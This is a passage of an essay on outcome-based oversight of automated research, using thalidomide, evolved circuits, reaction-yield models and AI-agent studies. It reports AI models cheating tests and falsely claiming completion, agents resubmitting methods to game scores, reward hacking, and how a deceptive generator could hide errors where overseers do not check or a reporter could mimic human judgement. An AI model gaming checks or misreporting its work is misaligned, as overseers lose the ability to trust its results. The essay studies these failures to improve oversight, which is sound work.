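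The four chips differed in manufacturer, temperature and power supply, among other things, according to *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009), a Brazilian student report on that experiment. Each candidate's score was its worst result on the four chips, so it could not succeed by exploiting the peculiarities of one chip. The final circuit worked on all four. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change in output and kept working at −50 °C, although it took a few cycles to respond when the tone changed.

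The varied conditions may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the circuits could also use a 6-megahertz clock signal supplied to the chips. Still, the new circuit was easier to explain as well as more robust. An ordinary digital simulation reproduced its behaviour, and its central mechanism used only three cells. A circuit that works on four different chips can't depend on a quirk of one chip, and such a quirk probably made the 1996 circuit so hard to understand.

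Testing on four chips at once requires more equipment but little extra time. The number of tests needed rises quickly, though, when more conditions matter and they interact. Five settings for each of six conditions give 15,625 combinations. An explanation can shorten the list by showing which conditions are likely to matter. More testing also can't reveal the effect of a condition that nobody has thought to vary and that hasn't varied by chance.

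### Suggesting harms that nobody measured

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors did not need to know how it worked to establish that it helped people sleep. It also seemed unusually safe, because mice survived very large doses. Some doctors gave it to pregnant women for sleeplessness or nausea. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborns, and the company withdrew it from the German market. By common estimates, it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

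The claim that thalidomide was a sedative remained true even after doctors discovered that it harmed embryos. Evidence that adults slept well on it did not show whether it was safe for embryos.

Researchers did not find the protein responsible until 2010. In *Identification of a Primary Target of Thalidomide Teratogenicity*, Ito, Ando and colleagues described attaching thalidomide to tiny beads, mixing the beads with extracts of human cells and identifying the proteins that stuck. The drug had bound to cereblon, part of a cellular system that marks other proteins for destruction. Later experiments showed that thalidomide changes which proteins cereblon marks. In 2018 two groups reported that the drug causes cereblon to mark SALL4, a protein that embryos need for normal limb development. People born with a faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have limb defects similar to those that thalidomide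 causes.

This discovery helped explain why thalidomide causes limb defects in rabbits and monkeys but seldom in mice or rats. Mouse cereblon has the amino acid isoleucine where human cereblon has valine, at a position that matters for the drug's effect. When researchers changed that one amino acid in mice, thalidomide destroyed several of the proteins it destroys in human cells, and pregnant mice lost their fetuses. Mouse SALL4 also differs from human SALL4 in a way that protects it, which may explain why mice with altered cereblon are still an imperfect model of the harm to humans.

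Knowing the mechanism has also helped chemists design newer drugs, though the best-known ones were developed before it was discovered. Chemists developed lenalidomide and pomalidomide by modifying thalidomide and testing the effects, and lenalidomide was already on the market in 2005. In 2014 two research groups found that lenalidomide makes cereblon mark two proteins for destruction. The cells of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, need these proteins to survive. Chemists have since designed compounds such as iberdomide to remove them more effectively. They have also attached cereblon-binding chemical groups to other molecules in order to destroy proteins of their choice.

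Developers of these drugs can now check whether a candidate destroys SALL4 in human cells. Nobody could have designed that safety test without knowing something about the mechanism. A candidate that passes could still be dangerous, because researchers have linked at least one other protein, p63, to thalidomide's effects on embryos.

Knowing the mechanism would not necessarily have prevented the disaster. In 1957 biochemists had not yet discovered the marking system that cereblon belongs to. Someone who knew that thalidomide bound to cereblon would also have needed to know that this binding led to the loss of SALL4, and what SALL4 does in an embryo. The company would then have had to act on the warning.

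A test on pregnant rabbits might have given the same warning at a modest cost, though a test on only mice or rats might not have. Regulators now generally expect companies to test a new drug on pregnant animals of two species, usually a rodent and a rabbit, whether or not anyone knows how the drug works. For harms people already know to look for, routine tests like these are a good substitute for an explanation, and often more useful than one. The arrhythmia trial showed how badly a plausible mechanism can mislead when people rely on it instead of measuring the outcome.

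Routine tests are worse at detecting unfamiliar harms. A laboratory can't measure every effect of a molecule on every tissue at every stage of life, and testing for each additional outcome takes more animals, time and money. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers decide which effects to test for first. Without that knowledge, people often discover an unfamiliar harm only after the product has harmed users.

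### Locating the fault when a result fails

Engineers usually divide a circuit into parts with separate jobs, so a wrong output suggests which part to inspect. Thompson's evolved circuit had no such parts. When it performed worse in a new area of the chip, he could not trace the problem to a particular cell.

Thompson didn't need to diagnose the problem, because another circuit from the same final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new area, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. Those generations would have taken around seven hours, with 50 candidates in each and about five seconds per test. Searching again took less work than diagnosis would have, since even Thompson's later analysis left the core of the circuit unexplained.

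This works when trials are quick and inexpensive, failures are harmless, and the score reflects whatever went wrong. It also requires continued access to the generator and the test equipment. A factory whose new battery material begins to fail in customers' cars would struggle to meet those conditions, because each trial might take months and the original test evidently didn't detect the problem.

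An explanation lets people check a process partway through. Suppose a process has 64 steps, one of which is faulty, and the fault affects everything after it. Someone who knows what the material should look like after each step can inspect it halfway, decide which half contains the fault, and repeat within that half, finding the faulty step in six inspections. Someone who can judge only the finished product may have to replace the steps one at a time, which could take 63 trials.

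A fault caused by a combination of ingredients is harder to find by replacing ingredients. Twenty ingredients form 190 pairs, any of which might be incompatible. In Molecule.one's Gemini project, chemists found the incompatible pair by examining what the failed reactions had produced, which is much quicker than trying every pair. They could do this without a full explanation of the new reaction because they knew enough chemistry to recognise what had gone wrong.

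### Ruling out rival hypotheses

By 2010 researchers had proposed dozens of mechanisms for thalidomide's harm, including damage to DNA, chemical stress in cells and the loss of growing blood vessels. Recording more limb defects would have done little to show which was right, because researchers had designed each one to explain the defects.

To distinguish between some of these explanations, Ito and colleagues made a version of cereblon that still joined its usual partners but barely bound thalidomide, and added it to zebrafish embryos. The drug then did much less damage to the developing fins. We would expect this if thalidomide acts through cereblon, but not if it attacks DNA directly. The experiment did not rule out damage to blood vessels, which could still be a later effect of thalidomide binding to cereblon.

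It also did not settle what happens after the drug binds. The drug doesn't appear to cause the breakdown of SALL4 in zebrafish, so the loss of SALL4 can't explain their damaged fins, and p63 is a more likely cause. A successful test of the first step in a mechanism doesn't confirm the later steps, which need their own evidence.

Ruling out a rival mechanism still takes a test, and an explanation helps people choose which test to run. A large screen may rule out a rival by luck, as in Maria's laboratory, where several other oxidants failed to match TEMPO and so showed that being an oxidant was not enough. But a screen designed to find high yields will usually contain few experiments for which two mechanisms predict different results. One well-chosen experiment can then do more to distinguish them than thousands of further wells, although working out what each mechanism predicts takes time.

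### When a correct prediction does not support the reason for it

An explanation adds nothing if the prediction would have succeeded just as well without it. In 2018, chemists argued over such a case involving Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, which uses palladium to bond carbon to nitrogen.

In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues ran about 4,000 reactions that combined 15 carbon-containing starting materials, four ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium), three bases and more than 20 additives that might interfere with the reaction. They described the ingredients by computed chemical properties, such as the charges on atoms and the frequencies at which bonds vibrate. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict yields from these properties, using 70% of the reactions.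 On the remaining reactions, its predictions had an R² of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

The team also looked at which properties the model relied on most. The additive properties among them suggested that some additives were reacting with the palladium and deactivating it, and a separate experiment supported this.

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco, published a critical comment later that year. They replaced the chemical properties of each ingredient with random numbers, using the same numbers every time that ingredient appeared. Models trained on these numbers predicted the yields about as well as the original model.

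Random numbers can identify an additive even though they contain no chemical information. Each additive appeared with up to 180 combinations of the other ingredients (15 × 4 × 3), so a random 70% of the data would include about 126 reactions with each additive. From those, a model can learn that a particular additive tends to lower the yield. It can then predict yields in the other 54 or so reactions without any information about the additive's structure. The original model's success on this test was therefore not evidence that it had learned chemistry.

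A harder test would use additives that were missing from the training data, because a random tag carries no information about a new ingredient. The original paper included such tests, but Chuang and Keiser argued that these did not distinguish the two kinds of model either. This can happen because even a model with no information about a new additive can predict a good deal from the other three ingredients.

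Estrada and colleagues, including most of the original team, replied that the model with chemical properties did significantly better than the random ones when predicting reactions with ingredients outside the training data. They argued that this justified using chemical properties.

The two sides were partly defending different claims. Chuang and Keiser were right that accurate predictions for familiar ingredients did not show that the model had used chemistry. If the reply's results are right, the chemical properties do improve predictions for unfamiliar ingredients. Neither finding confirms that additives disable the palladium, because a model can predict well from a property that only tends to occur alongside the cause. The evidence for that mechanism came mainly from the separate experiment.

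The random-number control needs only a computer and the existing data. If a generator gives reasons for its proposals, a laboratory could run a similar control by removing or scrambling the information those reasons mention. If the proposals still succeed as often as before, their success is not evidence for the reasons.

### Results without scientific reasoning

A language model can also propose an experiment, give a reason for it and report a success, even though no one tested the reason. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents ignore their evidence and leave their hypotheses untested.

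The study covered three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran with two kinds of *scaffold*, the software that prompts a model, operates its tools and returns the results. The models completed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent had to identify metal ions in a limited sample of a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating it and watching for changes.

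The agents did well on procedures when they had plenty of guidance. But on the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task to work out molecular structures from spectra, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

Ríos-García and colleagues then analysed a sample of the agents' written records. They labelled the steps where an agent proposed a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence, made a judgement, updated a belief or committed to an answer, and mapped how the steps depended on each other.

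| Pattern | Share of records containing it |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

In the tasks that depended on hypotheses, the share of records containing an untested hypothesis rose to 63%. Giving agents part of the record of an earlier successful run helped little on these tasks unless they received nearly all of it. Measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%, so Ríos-García and colleagues think the problem lies in the models.

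The 68% is the share of records in which an agent neglected some evidence, not the share of evidence that agents neglected. It was highest, at 82%, for tasks with a set procedure, where some results may have needed no response. The 60% for tasks that depended on hypotheses is more worrying.

The labels also came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, which could overlook flaws in its own reasoning. A check on 25 records reduces this concern: the model's labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. The larger uncertainties are whether a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer, and whether the rates apply to newer models. All three models in the study are older than GPT-5.4, which the TEMPO project used.

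Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process by which such agents produce scientific knowledge cannot justify that knowledge. A physical test can still justify a claim about an outcome, however the agent reached it. But their conclusion weakens the case for accepting the agent's explanation because its prediction succeeded. If agents often leave their hypotheses untested and still reach some correct answers, a correct answer is weak evidence that the hypothesis behind it was right.

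### When a machine's explanation counts

An explanation from a machine should count as support for a mechanism claim only if it predicts a new outcome that rival accounts do not, and the prediction passes a test. The outcome has to be new because a fluent model can make almost any explanation fit results it already has. If rival accounts predicted the same outcome, the test would support them equally.

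Human explanations should meet the same standard, and the cereblon explanation of thalidomide did. It implied that changing one amino acid would make mice respond to the drug more like humans, which nobody would have expected if thalidomide simply damaged DNA. GPT-5.4's guesses about TEMPO have not met the standard, because no experiment has tested them against each other.

How strongly a passed test supports an explanation depends on the likelihood ratio. If the explanation gives the outcome a 90% chance and its best rival gives it 15%, the ratio is six. If the rival gives it 80%, the ratio is only about 1.1. The comparison covers only the rivals that someone has thought of.

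Selective reporting is also a danger here, because machines can produce explanations as easily as candidate reactions. If a model offers 20 wrong explanations, and each one's prediction has an independent 15% chance of coming true anyway, there is a 96% chance that at least one prediction will come true. The laboratory should therefore record every explanation and its prediction before the experiment, and report the failures as well as the successes.

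If only the machine can work out what its explanation implies for a new case, a correct prediction may reflect the machine's skill at forecasting rather than the explanation that people have read. A laboratory can check this by giving the written explanation to a chemist who has not seen the machine's forecast and asking what should happen in the next experiment. If the chemist can't tell, people have another prediction to test but not yet an explanation they can use.

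## What an overseer learns about the machine from its confirmed results

When a laboratory can't explain a machine's results, an overseer still has to decide how far to rely on the machine. The overseer needs to know whether a particular result is sound and whether to trust the machine's next claim. *Outcome-based oversight* means judging the machine's work by whether its results pass tests, without following how it reached them.

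A passed test is direct evidence for the claim it tested. The measured yields show that TEMPO raises yields, and they would count just as much if a student had suggested the additive. But an overseer could be nearly certain about TEMPO and still know very little about the model's next idea, because for that idea the result is only one entry in a track record, and it may not be clear whose record it is. Three of the four proposals tested in Maria's laboratory succeeded, but human chemists had picked those four from GPT-5.4's top-ranked proposals, so 75% is the success rate of the model and the chemists together. With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval also runs from about 19% to 99%.

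### How far a clean record reaches

After *n* successes and no failures, the limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the chance of *n* successes in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, drops to 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It also applies to a machine's record, where each trial is a new claim and a failure is a false claim that people accepted. After 300 successes, the limit on the machine's failure rate is about 1%.

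The 1% limit on the failure rate holds only if future claims resemble past ones, the record is complete and the verdicts are right. Laboratories tend to break the first condition by moving a successful machine to harder problems. Suppose all 300 successes involved couplings of familiar compounds, and 10% of next year's claims will be about an unfamiliar kind of crystal. The record doesn't rule out all of the crystal claims failing, so the limit for all claims rises from 1% to nearly 11% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%).

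Harder tasks can also produce kinds of failure that were rare on easier ones. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) report that cheating and overstated success seem to get worse as tasks get harder. In their most extreme examples, which were coding tasks that nobody could complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%, according to the models' developers. An overseer who had seen only a model's record on solvable tasks would have little warning of this.

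An overseer can get some warning by testing the machine on harder problems than it was trained on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of physics problems at three levels, where people can check answers only at levels 1 and 2. They can train a machine on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence of how it would do on level 3. A laboratory could similarly withhold a whole family of known compounds from the generator and then ask for claims about that family. The evidence is indirect, because the step from level 2 to level 3 may differ from the step before it.

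Incomplete reporting can make a poor machine look perfect. A machine that fails 10% of the time would almost never produce 300 successes in a row. But if the laboratory reports only the successes, it will have 300 of them after about 333 attempts.

When a test misses some false claims, the overseer has to take the limit on the machine's failure rate that a perfect test would give and divide it by the share of false claims the test detects. After 300 passes, the limit is about 1% if the test detects every false claim, 2% if it detects half, and 10% if it detects a tenth. The test detects none of the false claims that exploit a flaw it shares with the generator, so the passes set no limit on how common those claims are.

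Mo suggests checking agents less in domains where people have verified them extensively, and more in new applications. Software would check all work. People would inspect random samples and anything the software flagged, and would fully review high-stakes claims. This seems a sensible use of a track record because it bases trust on the agent's record in each domain. The random samples are the most valuable part because they keep adding to the record after other checks have relaxed. Since they come from current work, they can also reveal that the machine has started making a different kind of claim.

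### Selecting claims with a fixed test

A machine's track record on a test becomes less informative when developers also use that test to train the machine, because the training rewards every claim that passes, including those that pass because of the test's flaws. This can happen without the developers or the machine intending it.

The thousand-claim example shows how far this can go when a flaw always lets 3% of false claims pass. Suppose each new round of claims has the same mixture of kinds as the claims that passed the previous round.

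| Rounds of selection | Share of new claims that pass | Share of new claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 58% |
| 5 | 95% | 51% |
| 10 | 96% | 38% |
| 20 | 98% | 18% |

Selection helps a lot at first because it removes ordinary false claims. After two rounds almost none are left, and selection mainly favors claims that exploit the flaw, because they pass slightly more often than true ones. From then on the pass rate rises while the share of true claims falls, so an overseer who saw only the pass rate would think the generator was still improving.

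The decline depends on the test rejecting some true claims. If it passed them all, the share of true claims would level off instead of falling. Real training also changes a generator in ways that a fixed list of kinds doesn't capture. But Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pattern when human reviewers replace the test. They expect training on the reviewers' approval to concentrate the remaining errors among those the reviewers are least likely to notice.

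*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their builders, most of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. In one, a program learning to play a video game sought out hallucinations within the game that made it appear to succeed. The collection includes only surprising cases, so it shows that such behaviour happens in many kinds of system but not how often.

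The collection also includes real discoveries, such as designs for quantum optics experiments that seemed impossible. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both the discoveries and the exploits. An overseer therefore can't treat a surprising success as a sign that something has gone wrong. A better sign is a gap between the machine's scores on the test used for selection and its scores on a test not used for selection. Crystallographers make a similar comparison between the ordinary and free R values.

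### Supervising the steps as well as the answer

Developers can also train a machine on how it reaches its answers. *Outcome supervision* rewards a correct final answer, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step of the reasoning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic problems. They trained some language models by rewarding correct final answers and others by having them imitate people's step-by-step solutions. Each model produced 96 solutions to each problem, and the team chose one either by a majority vote on the answer or by using a *reward model*, a second model trained to score solutions. Human raters looked for wrong steps in solutions that had reached the correct answer.

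| Training | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Someone who looked only at the answers would have rated the two kinds of training about equal. They differed in the reasoning behind the correct answers, although the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

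Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the answer labels it had learned from. They caution that this may be specific to their set of problems. In school arithmetic, bad reasoning rarely gives the right number, so a model has to learn a good deal about correct steps to predict correct answers.

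In 2023 Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder mathematics. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, significantly outperforming outcome supervision. Training their best reward model took 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which they also released.

More recent work complicates the comparison between checking final answers and grading steps. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to game, whereas a step-grader is usually a learned model, which can be biased and can be exploited during training. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that these graders typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets. They also did worse than general language models prompted to criticise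 each step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding only answers lets models rely on memorised patterns and other shortcuts, while rewarding steps can make their reasoning unstable and needlessly long.

Outcome supervision can also make models better at checking steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that were rewarded only for their final judgement of a piece of work but also became better at locating the first wrong step. On tasks in which AI agents take a series of actions, three models improved their accuracy at locating that step by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics, because an agent can fail by leaving something out or gathering too little evidence. A laboratory faces the same difficulty when an experiment lacks a control, since every recorded step may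 be correct.

When nobody can explain a result, the main obstacle is finding someone to judge the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that even when a machine's reasoning is fully readable, establishing whether each step is valid may take experts or formal proof. Any numerate adult can check a step in school arithmetic, but if GPT-5.4 writes that TEMPO might speed up the return of copper to its active state, a chemist can understand the sentence without being able to say whether it is true.

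An overseer can judge other steps without knowing the mechanism, by checking whether the machine tested its hypothesis, took account of the results and recorded its failures. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built software that does some of this checking for agents looking for hidden laws in simulated experiments. They examined one model's failed runs and found that about a quarter of the failures came from the model keeping a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it.

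The software marks every result as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each hypothesis, and updates the marks after every experiment. Before the agent submits its final answer, it receives the whole record and can revise the answer or run more experiments. On a set of enzyme problems, accuracy was up to 21% higher, in relative terms, than with the best alternative method. Unsupported claims and failures to revise beliefs also became less common.

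The same language model proposes the hypotheses and assigns a degree of belief to each, so the record isn't an independent check. It would still be useful to a human reader. A chemist who couldn't judge whether a hypothesis was plausible could still see that the agent had kept it despite five conflicting results.

### When the measurement looks right and the fact is wrong

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a machine to report information about the world that its internal calculations contain but the overseer's instruments don't show.

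"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. A search then finds the actions whose predicted footage people rate most highly. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the footage alone. They will approve a plan if the footage shows a safe diamond, even though the diamond is gone. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented what really happened.

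An obvious remedy is to train another part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that this training could produce two very different reporters. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has represented, while the *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers in every training case, so the training data can't favour the honest one, the direct translator. If the people who labelled the cases made mistakes, the data would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

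The A-Lab's crystals could serve as a laboratory example. Suppose researchers train a model to classify crystals as ordered or disordered, using labels that chemists assigned from diffraction patterns. The model might learn to predict whether the atoms are ordered, or to predict what chemists would conclude from the patterns. These predictions would nearly always match for magnesium and nickel, but they could differ for tin and antimony, where a chemist's label could easily be wrong. Testing the model on samples whose order chemists had established by another method would show which it had learned, at least for crystals of that kind.

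Christiano and colleagues favor adding more independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might produce misleading readings on all of them. They wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of a single way it might fail. That standard is much stricter than a chemistry laboratory needs for its ordinary mistakes, which a second kind of measurement often exposes. The vault is also hypothetical, and the argument shows that the human simulator could arise, not that it usually does.

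### Honest mistakes and selected evidence

Misleading measurements can come from a generator that is honestly mistaken or from one that selects what its overseer sees. An honestly mistaken generator makes errors where its data or assumptions are bad, regardless of what anyone plans to check, whereas the errors of a generator that selects the evidence are concentrated where nobody checks.

Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code. A review that would catch any innocent bug may miss one the employee hid, so the reviewer also needs some reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything. A generator can produce errors that escape review without having anything like a motive, because selection on a fixed test leaves the errors that the test misses.

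Suppose a generator submits 200 claims, 20 of them false, and the overseer can check 20 claims thoroughly. If the overseer chooses the 20 at random after the generator has submitted everything, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 89%, whether the errors are honest and scattered or all lie outside the kind of claim the overseer usually checks. If the overseer always checks that same kind of claim and the errors lie elsewhere, the chance is zero.

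Several other safeguards work against both kinds of generator. Separate software can log every run and keep the raw data, so that neither carelessness nor selection removes the failures. The laboratory can keep some tests inaccessible to the generator, and another laboratory can repeat the work with its own instruments. The manual repeats of the TEMPO reactions would probably have exposed either kind of error in the main claim.

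Asking the generator how confident it is, or which of its results look weak, helps mainly when its mistakes aren't deliberate. Carlsmith's method of extrapolating from easier problems has the same limitation, as he acknowledges, because a system that manipulated the evidence could behave well on only those problems. An overseer who doesn't know whether the generator is deceptive should therefore start with safeguards that don't depend on its cooperation, such as random checks and automatic logs, which are also among the cheapest.

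### Judging automated research by its outputs

Carlsmith's essay is about alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks people may need AI systems to do much of this research, because human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up with automated work on making AI more capable. People would then have to judge whether the AI systems' research is good.

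He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering its authors' reputations and its peer review. Most judgements use both. We often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work. We may not have that reason with an AI system, so we have to rely more on evaluating the output.

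AI systems can help people evaluate outputs, for example by breaking a task into smaller ones or by debating each other in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that such help can close every gap in expertise. A large team of untrained people probably still could not assess new work in string theory, however well someone divided up the task.

Evaluation is also harder in some fields than in others. Some work aims to improve a single number. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people judge whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and he thinks their record is fairly good because experiments and mathematics keep correcting them. In conceptual work such as philosophy, people mostly have to rely on their own reasoning, and their record is much weaker. He is therefore most hopeful about automating empirical alignment research, which could then help people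 find better ways to evaluate the rest. An automated laboratory's yield is a single number to improve, while judging its claims about what it has made is normal science.

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, even about AI systems that aren't trying to undermine the research. Developers can't safely find out whether a powerful system is dangerous by releasing it and watching, so they rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge what those measures imply, and there may be no clear way to check that judgement.

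The evidence may also be less varied than it looks. Suppose ten papers by the same AI system each double the odds that the next system is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but the factor could be close to two if they all depend on one untested assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often recovers from such errors, as physicists did when they abandoned the idea that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Recovery depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. Wrongly trusting TEMPO would do little harm, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Outcome-based oversight is therefore better justified in most chemistry than in deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe.

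*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in automated alignment research on problems where outcomes are relatively easy to measure. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on a small open model and sharing their results.

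| Test | How the researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for each fault | The agents optimised their methods against the scores | Scores rose for all ten faults |
| One further benchmark for each fault, hidden from the agents | To check generalisation and choose one method for the tests below | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten |
| Petri, an automated audit using simulated conversations | To test the chosen method | Better than the untrained model in almost every comparison |
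| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | To repeat the chosen method | The improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted |

Human researchers chose the faults, the benchmarks and the scoring rule for these tests, and they rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. They also found that optimising against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised, as one would expect if the agents' methods were partly fitting that benchmark.

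Each agent had to describe its method and the reasons for it before seeing any results. The system then locked the description, so the agent could not invent a reason afterwards. But the benchmarks tested whether the method worked, not whether the stated reason was correct.

Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for its fault, but no cheating attempt became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor detected, so if it missed half, the true rate would be nearly 5%. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

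For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' advantage, and they don't treat the comparison as direct.

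The results support trusting similar agents with similar faults, provided people keep testing the methods those agents produce. They are much less reassuring about faults nobody has identified, because there is no benchmark for those faults to optimise against or hold out for testing. Chen and colleagues class eliciting latent knowledge as a task that is hard to supervise.

In a further experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent was optimising against Petri, so the 65% is weaker evidence of better behaviour than the audits of the smaller models, where Petri was not used to choose the method.
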